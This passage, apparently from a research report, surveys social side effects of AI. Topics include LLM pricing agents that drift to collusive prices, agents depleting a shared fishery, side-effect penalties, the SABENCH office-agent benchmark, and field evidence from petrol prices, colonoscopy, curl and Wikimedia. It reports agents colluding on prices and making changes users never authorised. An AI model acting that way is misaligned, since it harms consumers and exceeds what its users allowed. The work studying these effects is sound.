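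Language models can arrive at high prices without such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes from one round to the next. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their prices quickly settled above the competitive price, the level at which neither seller would gain by changing its price alone.

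Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed only in a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit. The other pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher under the first, with profits close to what a monopolist would earn. To find out why, they reset some runs to an earlier round and replaced the agent's notes with ones that warned against a price war. Prices then rose substantially, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause. A later version of the paper reports that the main result holds for the much newer GPT-5.2.

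Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and found a weaker effect. At a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. The profit-focused instructions led to prices above the competitive level in 76 per cent of 21 runs, compared with 29 per cent for the other instructions. The result therefore depended on both the model and the wording, so an assessor who tested one model with one set of instructions could have reported either a serious problem or almost none.

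Garra also tested remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from profits brought them close to it, and adding a seller who set prices at random had the strongest effect.

The number and variety of sellers matter too. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature at a time. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and "short-sighted" agents had instructions to maximise short-term profit.

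| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most experiments of this kind use two sellers. On these figures, a result from two sellers would understate the problem in a market of three and greatly overstate it in a market of five. A difference in model size did not weaken collusion, because the smaller model followed the larger one, but differences in goals or data did. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, found that prices stayed high even when the firms used different pricing agents. "Use different models" is therefore poor general advice unless the assessor can say which difference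 should help.

All these agents compete in a simple market where price is almost the only decision. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for researchers to collect large-scale market data.

### Agents that share a resource

GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents overuse a shared resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the design. Five agents, all running the same language model, share a resource such as a fishery. Each month they privately decide how much to take, then discuss the results. The remaining stock grows back at a fixed rate, and a run lasts 12 months. The "sustainability threshold" is the most the agents can take together without shrinking the next month's stock.

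Slight overuse can exhaust a shared resource. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the stock doubles each month, up to a limit of 100. If five agents take 10 tonnes each per month, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, and over a year they catch 600 tonnes. If each tries to take 12 tonnes instead, which doesn't look reckless by itself, they leave 40, which grows to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grows to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake, having caught 160 tonnes in total.

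Most groups of agents failed the original test. Piatti and colleagues reported that even the best model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of taking too much, and later experiments got better results by having agents consider them explicitly. Piatti and colleagues had also improved results by prompting agents to ask what would happen if everybody acted as they did. These gains came from changing the agents' instructions while the resource stayed the same.

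A shared resource can collapse even if the agents using it cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which studies agents drawing on a shared energy supply, first calculates whether any pattern of use could have sustained the resource. Without that step, an experimenter could set demand above what the resource can supply and blame the agents for the shortage.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) deliberately includes a setting in which a fishery cannot feed all five agents. The agents could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. They readily drafted rules that would remove a member to save the rest, but almost never passed them. The experimenters could also change how willing the agents were to make sacrifices. Operators who want to know how their own agents would behave therefore have to test them with the instructions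 and shortages they will face.

### Penalties for side effects

Computer scientists have also tried to design individual agents that avoid harmful side effects. Many agents learn by earning points for a task. A cleaning robot that earns points only for speed loses none for knocking over a vase in its path. Listing every object it must not break is impractical, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for unnecessary damage.

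In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty based on "relative reachability", which measures how many situations the agent has made harder or impossible to reach. Let R(*x*, *y*) be 1 if situation *y* is immediately available from *x*, a smaller number if getting there takes many steps, and 0 if it is impossible. If *s* is the current situation and *b* is the baseline, the situation in which the agent had done nothing, then:

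penalty = average over all *y* of max(0, R(*b*, *y*) − R(*s*, *y*))

The agent's score is its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose a robot can save time worth 2 points by pushing a box into a corner, but it cannot get the box out again, which makes 30 per cent of all situations unreachable. With β = 10, the penalty subtracts 3 points, more than the 2 gained, so the robot takes the longer route.

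An agent's behavior also depends on the baseline it uses to measure its effects. An agent that compares the world with its starting state may try to prevent every change, including changes that other people want, such as a diner eating a meal. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted may undo its own good work. In one test, such an agent could earn points by taking a vase off a conveyor belt, but then had a reason to put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues solved both problems in small grid worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

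Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, looks at what the agent could still achieve. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action *a* that changes how well it could pursue them:

penalty = average over goals *i* of |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, nothing)|

Q*ᵢ* is the number of points the agent could expect to earn on goal *i* after the action. Because the formula counts increases as well as decreases, it also discourages the agent from gaining more power than the task requires. In small grid worlds, agents avoided damage even when the extra goals were random. A follow-up study used SafeLife, a larger test environment with patterns that grow and interact. A single random goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

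### Why the penalty can miss collective harm

Both penalties measure the difference one agent's action makes. Suppose five stopped cars are enough to block an ambulance's way down a street, and eight robotaxis stop there. If any one of them had driven on, the other seven would still have blocked the way, so each car's penalty for the blockage is zero. An agent unsure how many others will stop could count the chance that its own stop would make the difference, as in the threshold calculation in the previous section, but it would need a good estimate of what the other cars will do.

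Doing nothing is also a poor baseline for a vehicle, because for a car in traffic it means standing still, which was the harmful action in San Francisco. Another gap in attainable utility preservation is that it protects only the agent's own ability to pursue goals. A robotaxi that can drive on as soon as it gets an answer has lost very little of that ability, whatever happens to the bus behind it.

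A fleet operator could apply the penalty to the whole fleet instead, comparing the street with all eight cars stopped to the street with none. This requires modeling the fleet as one agent, and it can still fail when several companies share a street. Suppose three companies own three, three and two of the eight cars. If any one company removed its cars, at least five would remain, so each company would find that its own cars made no difference to the ambulance.

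### Benchmarks for computer-using agents

Researchers developed the penalties in small artificial worlds where a program can list or learn the possible situations. The situations facing agents that now handle email and calendars are much harder to list, and recent research mostly measures these agents' side effects instead of penalizing them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised. A program compares this list with every change the agent made and counts any extra change as "collateral damage". For example, a user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent also sends new invitations to outside partners.

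Eleven models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They met the user's goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. In half of the runs with an unauthorised change, it affected somebody outside the user's workspace. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and a model's success rate did not reliably predict it. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the object was linked to others, such as one meeting in a series, as when it stood alone.

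In 45 tasks, the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before acting, such as which of two emails to forward. These tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark but produced 57 per cent of the runs with collateral damage. They also inflate the paper's figure of 12.8 per cent for successful runs with an unauthorised change, because the scoring program automatically marks the goal of an ambiguous task as met. Without them, the figure is 4.1 per cent. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary office work, because the researchers designed every task around a trap.

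*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes that a scoring guide cannot list beforehand every way a task might go wrong, including side effects such as an extra item in a shopping basket, and recommends a separate check of the whole run afterwards. Other benchmarks test whether the agent notices a danger in time. In OS-BLIND, from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every instruction is harmless and the problem becomes apparent only as the agent works. In *SEAM* (2026), an agent can spot a hazard, such as a drug interaction, only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own.

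These tests measure what an agent does to its user and the people nearby. SABENCH checks one run at a time and records whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did. An unrequested comment on a support ticket counts the same whether the support team receives one such comment that day or ten thousand. Testing for overload would require giving many agents access to the same ticket system at once and measuring how long an urgent request takes to reach a person. Such a test would not require changing the agents' permissions, because even authorised comments could fill the queue.

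## Social side effects measured in deployed systems

In field studies, researchers look for side effects of automation that people already use. They compare adopters with similar people or firms that did not adopt it, or with the same adopters before they began using it. They have examined effects on prices, professional skill, shared knowledge and volunteers' workload, though the quality of the evidence varies widely.

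### Petrol prices in Germany

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, whereas the pricing agents in the experiments above competed in invented ones. German stations must report every price change to a federal database, and software that sets their prices automatically became widely available in 2017. The economists examined whether the software raised margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale cost.

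No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the study inferred adoption from their prices. It looked for sudden, lasting shifts in three measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the three shifted at about the same time. Many of these shifts occurred in mid-2017, which supports the method.

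A station might also buy software because its local market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison with non-adopters. The economists therefore used how widely the brand's other stations had adopted the software, since head office decisions have little to do with any one station's local market.

In the 2020 working paper, margins rose by about 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with competitors. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The published version reports the same pattern. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too.

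An example with invented numbers shows why both stations have to adopt the software. Suppose each sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €50 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and draws 300 litres an hour from the other, so it earns 800 × €0.08 = €64 an hour. Once the rival matches the cut, each earns €40 an hour. Over a ten-hour day, the first station gains €20 from the cut if the rival takes five hours to respond, but loses about €98 if the rival's software responds in six minutes. A station with software therefore still profits from undercutting a slow rival, but neither station profits from undercutting once both have it.

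The main weakness is that adoption was inferred, so a station with a new, more active manager could be mistaken for an adopter. Random mistakes of this kind would make the effect seem smaller than it is, but mistakes concentrated at stations whose margins were about to rise would exaggerate it.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied online retailers and showed that simple rules for responding to rivals can raise prices without collusion, so higher margins do not prove that the programs learned to collude. In American rental housing, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps, so part of the software's effect was to make rents respond faster to demand. They also found signs that rents rose across a local market as more landlords adopted the software.

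A trial of the German software at one station in each town would probably have found no effect on margins.

### Doctors' detection rates

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines whether doctors who get used to this help find fewer adenomas without it.

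The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures for colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

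After AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether a patient got it, so doctors could not reserve the easy cases for examination without AI. But the comparison between the periods before and after the introduction was not randomised. The review lists other trends over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload, since tired doctors may miss more and the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382.

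A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, while and after they used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report how often each group found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

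AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The rate fell for six of the 13 doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

Both studies may be right, because they measured doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were alternating between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software. But their trial had no group that never used AI, and the inexperienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss.

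The trial was also too small to rule out a drop. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23 per cent to a rise to about 31 per cent. The lower end is a drop of 5 points, close to the Polish estimate. Such a drop would matter most to a health service if the AI stopped working at many hospitals at once.

### Similar work and fewer public answers

In an online experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, especially those by less creative writers. But these stories were also more like one another, so the collection became less varied even though each writer had a good reason to accept the help.

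Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed over four million works that more than 50,000 people had posted on an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators became about 25 per cent more productive, and viewers were more likely to mark their works as favourites. The subjects of their most original works became more novel, but the average novelty of their subjects fell. Because the artists chose whether to adopt the tools, the comparison is weaker than the experiment, but it covers work that people made for their own reasons.

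AI help may also reduce what people share publicly. When a programmer asks a question on a public site such as Stack Overflow, thousands of others can find the answer, but they cannot see a private conversation with a chatbot. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then much less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to these sites. The remaining posts received similar votes, so the decline was not limited to poor questions.

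Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no comparable decline in programming communities on Reddit, and suggested that social ties there gave people another reason to take part.

Wikipedia's editor numbers are also falling, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that active editors across its projects declined again and new accounts dropped steeply, although some projects gained editors. The foundation, which runs Wikipedia, links the decline to people who get answers from AI tools and never reach the site. The report has no comparison group to separate this effect from other causes, such as competition from video and social media.

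### AI errors and human forecasts

People who consult similar AI models could repeat the models' shared mistakes in their own judgements. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast.

Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. He concludes that consulting all three models is barely better than consulting one.

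That comparison needs care because errors correlate even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two people pick numbers at random around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 40 per cent of the events happen. The shared outcome has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and each person's guesses add 0.2² = 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.24 ÷ 0.28 = 0.86, higher than the models' errors did. A fair baseline would be the errors of individual human forecasters on the same questions. Better evidence of a common bias is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

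The next test was whether the models' views had reached people. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, three quantities matter:

- Δ, the change in the community forecast from before November 2022 to after the start of February 2023
- R, the distance from the earlier forecast to the true outcome
- D, the distance from the earlier forecast to the models' forecast

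The community did move towards the models, with a correlation of 0.20 between Δ and D. But people and models could both have been moving towards the truth, so Spiro estimated the two influences together:

Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + error

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, which means the community moved about 2 per cent of the way towards the models once the outcome was taken into account. The confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true figure could be zero or as much as 7 per cent.

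This result puts a limit on how large the effect could have been in one unusually skilled group shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Metaculus users are far more accurate than the models, and a median forecast barely moves if only a few of them copy a chatbot. The test would have detected an effect of the estimated size only 23 per cent of the time. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise this to 80 per cent, but the paper's standard error implies about 1,300. The AI forecasts also came from models released well after February 2023, so they may differ from what ChatGPT would have said at the time.

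The study gives a reason to doubt that AI introduced new errors. Before ChatGPT's release, the pattern of the community's errors across five subject areas already resembled the models', with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned people's mistakes from their writing. The resemblance disappeared after the release, but with five subject areas and only 60 questions from after the release, that change could easily be due to chance.

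### Security reports to curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. A small team maintains it, and anyone may report a security flaw. Until January 2026, the project paid rewards for reports of real flaws. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that it stopped because AI had brought a flood of reports of invented flaws. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight reports arrived in one week in 2025, and some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

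| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | 477 in total | 15% |
| 2025 | one every 50 hours | under 5% |
| 2026, once invented flaws had become rare | about one a day | 15–16% |
| 5 November 2026 | 45 in one email | 11% |

Better reports did not reduce the load, according to the rates for 2025 and 2026, which come from *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports of invented flaws have practically vanished since the spring, and that the team now receives a large volume of mostly accurate reports. Plausible reports need careful study, whereas false ones can often be dismissed in minutes. He estimates in his slides for a technical meeting, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that the work takes hours to days per issue.

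The same slides include an example from Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

The November email came from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search important open-source software for flaws. The curl project had asked to take part. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that of 45 claimed security flaws, the team confirmed five, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Thirteen days later, 11 of the problems were still unfixed. Stenberg called the reports high in quality but said they labeled bugs as security flaws far too readily, and that the project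 might reconsider taking part.

The reports are useful because attackers can no longer exploit a confirmed flaw once the team fixes it. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that curl was about to reach 30 published flaws by midyear, and he expected at least twice that number for the full year. Reporters get credit and users get safer software, while a few maintainers do most of the work of turning reports into fixes.

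In October, after several days with about ten new reports each, the curl team stopped handling minor flaws in private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped that outsiders would share the work and accepted that attackers would also see the flaws sooner. The overloaded queue thus slightly increased the risk to curl's users, which the reports were meant to reduce.

### Automated requests to Wikipedia

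Reference sites face a similar imbalance when programs called crawlers copy their pages, often to train AI models. Wikimedia stores popular pages in data centres near its readers, so those pages cost little to deliver. Crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from a central data centre at greater cost. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bots made up about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. On those figures, a bot's page view causes, on average, more than three times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

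Crawlers also use up spare capacity. Downloads of images and video from Wikimedia grew by 50 per cent from January 2024, mostly because of bots. When US president Jimmy Carter died that December, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. Some of its connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues, who work for the foundation, say the site should have coped with such a surge, and blame the higher everyday load.

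A Wikipedia editor who commented on their article put part of the blame on the Wikimedia Foundation, which had offered no bulk download of its images for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted them all had to request them one at a time. Mueller replied that crawlers also copied text that was available in bulk. By March 2026, the foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of automated requests, according to its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026).

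### Lost comparison groups and incomplete records

Nobody had to predict these effects to measure them. Curl's team first thought its problem was false reports, and learned only from its own records that accurate ones could be a heavier burden. But measuring effects rather than predicting them means learning about them later. The Polish study appeared more than three years after its last examination, and the first results on German petrol prices came about three years after the software spread.

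By then, the comparison group may no longer be unaffected. In 2025, curl received far more reports than before, while similar reward programmes, including those of Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or declined slightly. That contrast suggested that the cause was particular to curl, perhaps its rewards. But by 2026, Ruby was on Stenberg's list of 28 projects with the same overload. The effect of ending curl's rewards cannot be isolated either, because AI models improved in the same months. Repeating the Stack Overflow study's comparison today would set affected sites against other affected sites, because language models are now good at mathematics and Chinese programmers have capable models of their own.

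Existing records also limit what a study can find. The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) concludes that human readership is falling but cannot determine by how much, because some bots passed for people and the foundation has changed how it detects them. Page counts also miss readers who get Wikipedia's facts from an AI summary. Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026) describes a University of Washington paper estimating that Google's AI summaries had cut visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5 per cent. Google disputes that such visits are the right measure.

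An operator can avoid some of these problems by recording a baseline before it switches a system on and by introducing the system at randomly chosen sites first. Randomly choosing individual sites works for effects that stay within a site, such as a doctor's loss of skill. Rival petrol stations affect each other's prices, so the operator would have to randomly choose whole towns instead of individual stations.

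## Evidence from environmental accounting

Route-planning software might save a delivery van a litre of diesel. It might also make delivery cheaper, which could lead to a few extra trips across a city. Neither change would cause an incident to investigate, and researchers running a field study would struggle to separate the extra trips from ordinary swings in trade. Environmental accounting estimates such small effects and adds them up. Its main method is life-cycle assessment, which covers a product's impacts from raw materials and manufacture to use and disposal.

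Life-cycle assessment has two forms. An attributional assessment assigns a product its share of existing impacts. For a software product, this could include a share of the electricity and hardware in the data centre where it runs. A consequential assessment estimates how a decision, such as a company's decision to adopt the software, changes total impacts.

Attributional and consequential assessments can give different emissions figures for the same kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. Suppose half of a grid's electricity comes from wind, with almost no emissions, and half from gas, at 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh. An attributional assessment uses the average, 200 grams. But if the wind farms already produce all they can, gas plants have to meet any extra demand, so a consequential assessment uses 400 grams.

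Attributional shares should add up to the real total, which makes them easier to check against records. A consequential result depends on a comparison with a world that never happened, so nobody can check it directly. Assessors of second-order effects still need consequential results, because those results can include how people respond.

### Route planning for deliveries

*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a saving of 8 to 10 per cent from routing software at the parcel company UPS. Suppose a smaller firm makes 1,000 delivery trips a day, each using 100 kWh of diesel, or about ten litres. Routing software cuts fuel use by 10 per cent but uses 1 kWh of electricity per trip, a deliberately high guess. Each trip now uses 91 kWh, so the daily total falls from 100,000 to 91,000 kWh.

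Cheaper delivery may lead customers to order more often. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency causes extra use that cancels part or all of the saving.

| Extra trips | Energy per trip (kWh) | Daily total (kWh) | Change from before (kWh) | Share of the saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 91,000 | −9,000 | 0% |
| 3% | 91 | 93,730 | −6,270 | 30% |
| 5% | 91 | 95,550 | −4,450 | 51% |
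| 9.9% | 91 | about 100,000 | about 0 | 100% |
| 32% | 91 | 120,120 | +20,120 | 324% |

The saving disappears when trips increase by about 9.9 per cent. If a technology cuts energy per trip by a fraction η, after counting the energy it uses itself, the break-even increase in trips is η/(1 − η). Here η is 0.09, so the break-even increase is 0.09/0.91, or about 0.099. Energy per trip is the same in every row, so an attributional figure per trip would show a 9 per cent improvement even in the last row, where total energy has risen by a fifth.

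Rebound percentages are easy to misread. He and colleagues cite a long-run rebound of about 32 per cent for road transport. Such figures usually give the share of the saving that is lost, so the firm would keep about two-thirds of its saving. An analyst who read the figure as 32 per cent more trips would instead report a large increase in energy use.

Whether trips grow by 9.9 per cent depends on how far the price falls. If fuel makes up a fifth of the cost of delivery, a 10 per cent fuel saving lowers the price by at most 2 per cent, and trips would grow that much only if demand rose by about 5 per cent for every 1 per cent off the price. But shorter routes also save drivers' time and wear on vans. If the whole cost falls by 10 per cent, demand needs to rise by only about 1 per cent for every 1 per cent off the price. An assessor who considers only the fuel bill could badly underestimate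 the rebound.

### What "second order" means in ITU-T L.1480

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a standard method, L.1480, for estimating how digital services affect greenhouse gas emissions in other sectors. It published the method in December 2022 and approved a revised edition in July 2025, according to ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025).

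The standard uses "second order" more narrowly than the term was used for the San Francisco blackout. *Simplified Method for including Uncertainty and Sensitivity Aspects in Calculations* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), reproduces the definitions in the standard's 2022 edition. First order effects come from the physical existence of the digital service, and second order effects come from its use. Rebound belongs to a third group, "higher order" effects, which arise through "changes in consumption patterns, lifestyles and value systems". The ITU summary of the 2025 edition also lists rebound under higher order effects.

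| In the delivery example | L.1480 | Sense used for the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| The software's servers use electricity | First order | First-order |
| Each trip burns less fuel | Second order | First-order |
| Cheaper delivery leads to extra trips | Higher order | Second-order |
| The extra vans delay an ambulance | Not covered, because the standard deals only with greenhouse gases | Second-order |

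The standard's "net second order effect" is the second order saving minus the first order emissions. In energy terms, that is 10 − 1 = 9 kWh per trip, no matter how many extra trips follow. A company could therefore report a favourable net second order effect while its total emissions rose.

Deeper studies have to give rebound more attention. Bergmark (2023), in *An introduction to Recommendation ITU-T L.1480*, explains that a Tier 1 study has to assess higher order effects, while a Tier 2 study only has to identify them. A Tier 2 study of the delivery firm could mention extra trips without estimating their number.

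### Claims of avoided emissions

ETSI's method subtracts both first-order emissions and rebound from the emissions saved. One of its examples replaces travel to a ten-hour business meeting in Germany with a video link. Avoiding the travel saves 69,834 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, the video equipment and network cause 540, and rebound cancels 30 per cent of the difference. That leaves a saving of 48,503 grams, plus or minus 20,184, so ETSI concludes that the video meeting avoids emissions.

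The 30 per cent rebound is an assumption, and ETSI uses the same figure for remote analysis of medical scans and for telemedicine. In the uncertainty calculation for the meeting example, the rebound varies only between about 24 and 36 per cent. Some of the saving remains whenever rebound is below 100 per cent, so the assumption largely determines ETSI's conclusion.

Companies' estimates of the emissions their customers avoid by using their services have often left out rebound. Bieser, Coroamă and colleagues (2024), in *The greenhouse gas (GHG) reduction potential of ICT*, reviewed eight telecom operators that publish such estimates. For 2020, Swisscom put its customers' emission savings at 2.9 times its own emissions, BT at 3.1 times and the Japanese operator NTT at 10.5 times, although the companies sell similar services. Bieser and colleagues found that the operators counted only services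 likely to reduce emissions and disregarded rebound.

They also warn of double counting. Suppose home working cuts a city's commuting emissions by 40 per cent, and navigation software cuts the emissions of each remaining journey by 10 per cent. Two companies that assess their services separately could claim 50 per cent between them, but the combined saving is 46 per cent, because 54 per cent of the emissions remain (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54). The baseline is also difficult to set, because the longer people have worked from home, the harder it is to say how much they would otherwise travel.

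### One AI query and all data centres

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. People cite the per-prompt figure to argue that AI's energy use is trivial, and the data-centre totals to argue that it is enormous.

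Both figures can be right, because Google's is for one prompt and the 2025 total is for all data centres. A billion median prompts a day would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.02 per cent of that total. Data centres also store files, stream video, process payments and train AI models, which Google's figure excludes.

A median also doesn't reflect the heaviest uses, so an operator planning for a million requests needs the average. If 99 requests take 0.24 watt-hours each and one long task by an AI agent takes 100, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 1.24, about five times higher.

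An annual total hides sudden swings in demand, such as the load transfers in Virginia. It also cannot show how much energy one more prompt adds, because some of the equipment would be running anyway. A consequential assessment would have to determine whether the extra demand leads a company to install more servers.

### How much rebound AI causes

In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. A rebound above 100 per cent, where greater efficiency increases total use, is often called the Jevons paradox. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) raises the possibility of such a rebound in response to Google's claim that the energy used by a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold in a year.

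Total energy use can grow without such a large rebound. Suppose energy per prompt falls from 33 units to 1 while the number of prompts grows 50-fold, so total use rises from 33 units to 50. If prompts would have grown 10-fold without the improvement, total use would have reached 330 units. With the same 10-fold growth, the improvement would have cut that to 10, saving 320 units. The extra prompts used 40 units, so the rebound was 12.5 per cent of the saving. The 10-fold figure is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how much prompts would have grown without the improvement.

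Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence for rebound is. *Expert Assessment* (2025) describes it as one of the most empirically supported ways AI creates systemic environmental risks. But the review *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) found that environmental research on AI's systemic effects was limited and mostly conceptual, and that 31 per cent of the studies of these effects addressed rebound. Both judgements can be right if the strong evidence concerns older technologies such as cars and heating, and researchers have made few measurements for AI so far.

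He and colleagues say that no AI-specific rebound estimates exist for the sectors they studied, and they built their model from that older evidence. They used the jobs people do in American commercial buildings, industry and commercial transport to estimate how much of the energy used there AI could affect. They then drew 10,000 combinations of efficiency gains and rebound from wide ranges. The results, converted here to TWh, assume full adoption and combine electricity with other fuels.

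| Sector | Median change (TWh) | Range covering 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −64 | −147 to +23 |
| Industry | +366 | +144 to +642 |
| Transport | +328 | +117 to +592 |
| All three | +633 | +152 to +1,207 |

For comparison, US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. If the model is even roughly right, planners who look only at data centres miss most of AI's effect on energy use.

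However, the direction of each result depends heavily on the ranges chosen. In the model, a sector's energy use rises if the number representing its response to lower costs exceeds about 0.77. He and colleagues allowed 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings, where cheaper heating does little to increase demand for space, and 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. They acknowledge that their percentages of draws measure robustness within the model, not real-world probabilities. When they used a stricter method to convert published rebound figures into extra activity, the total increase halved, though they report that each sector's direction stayed the same.

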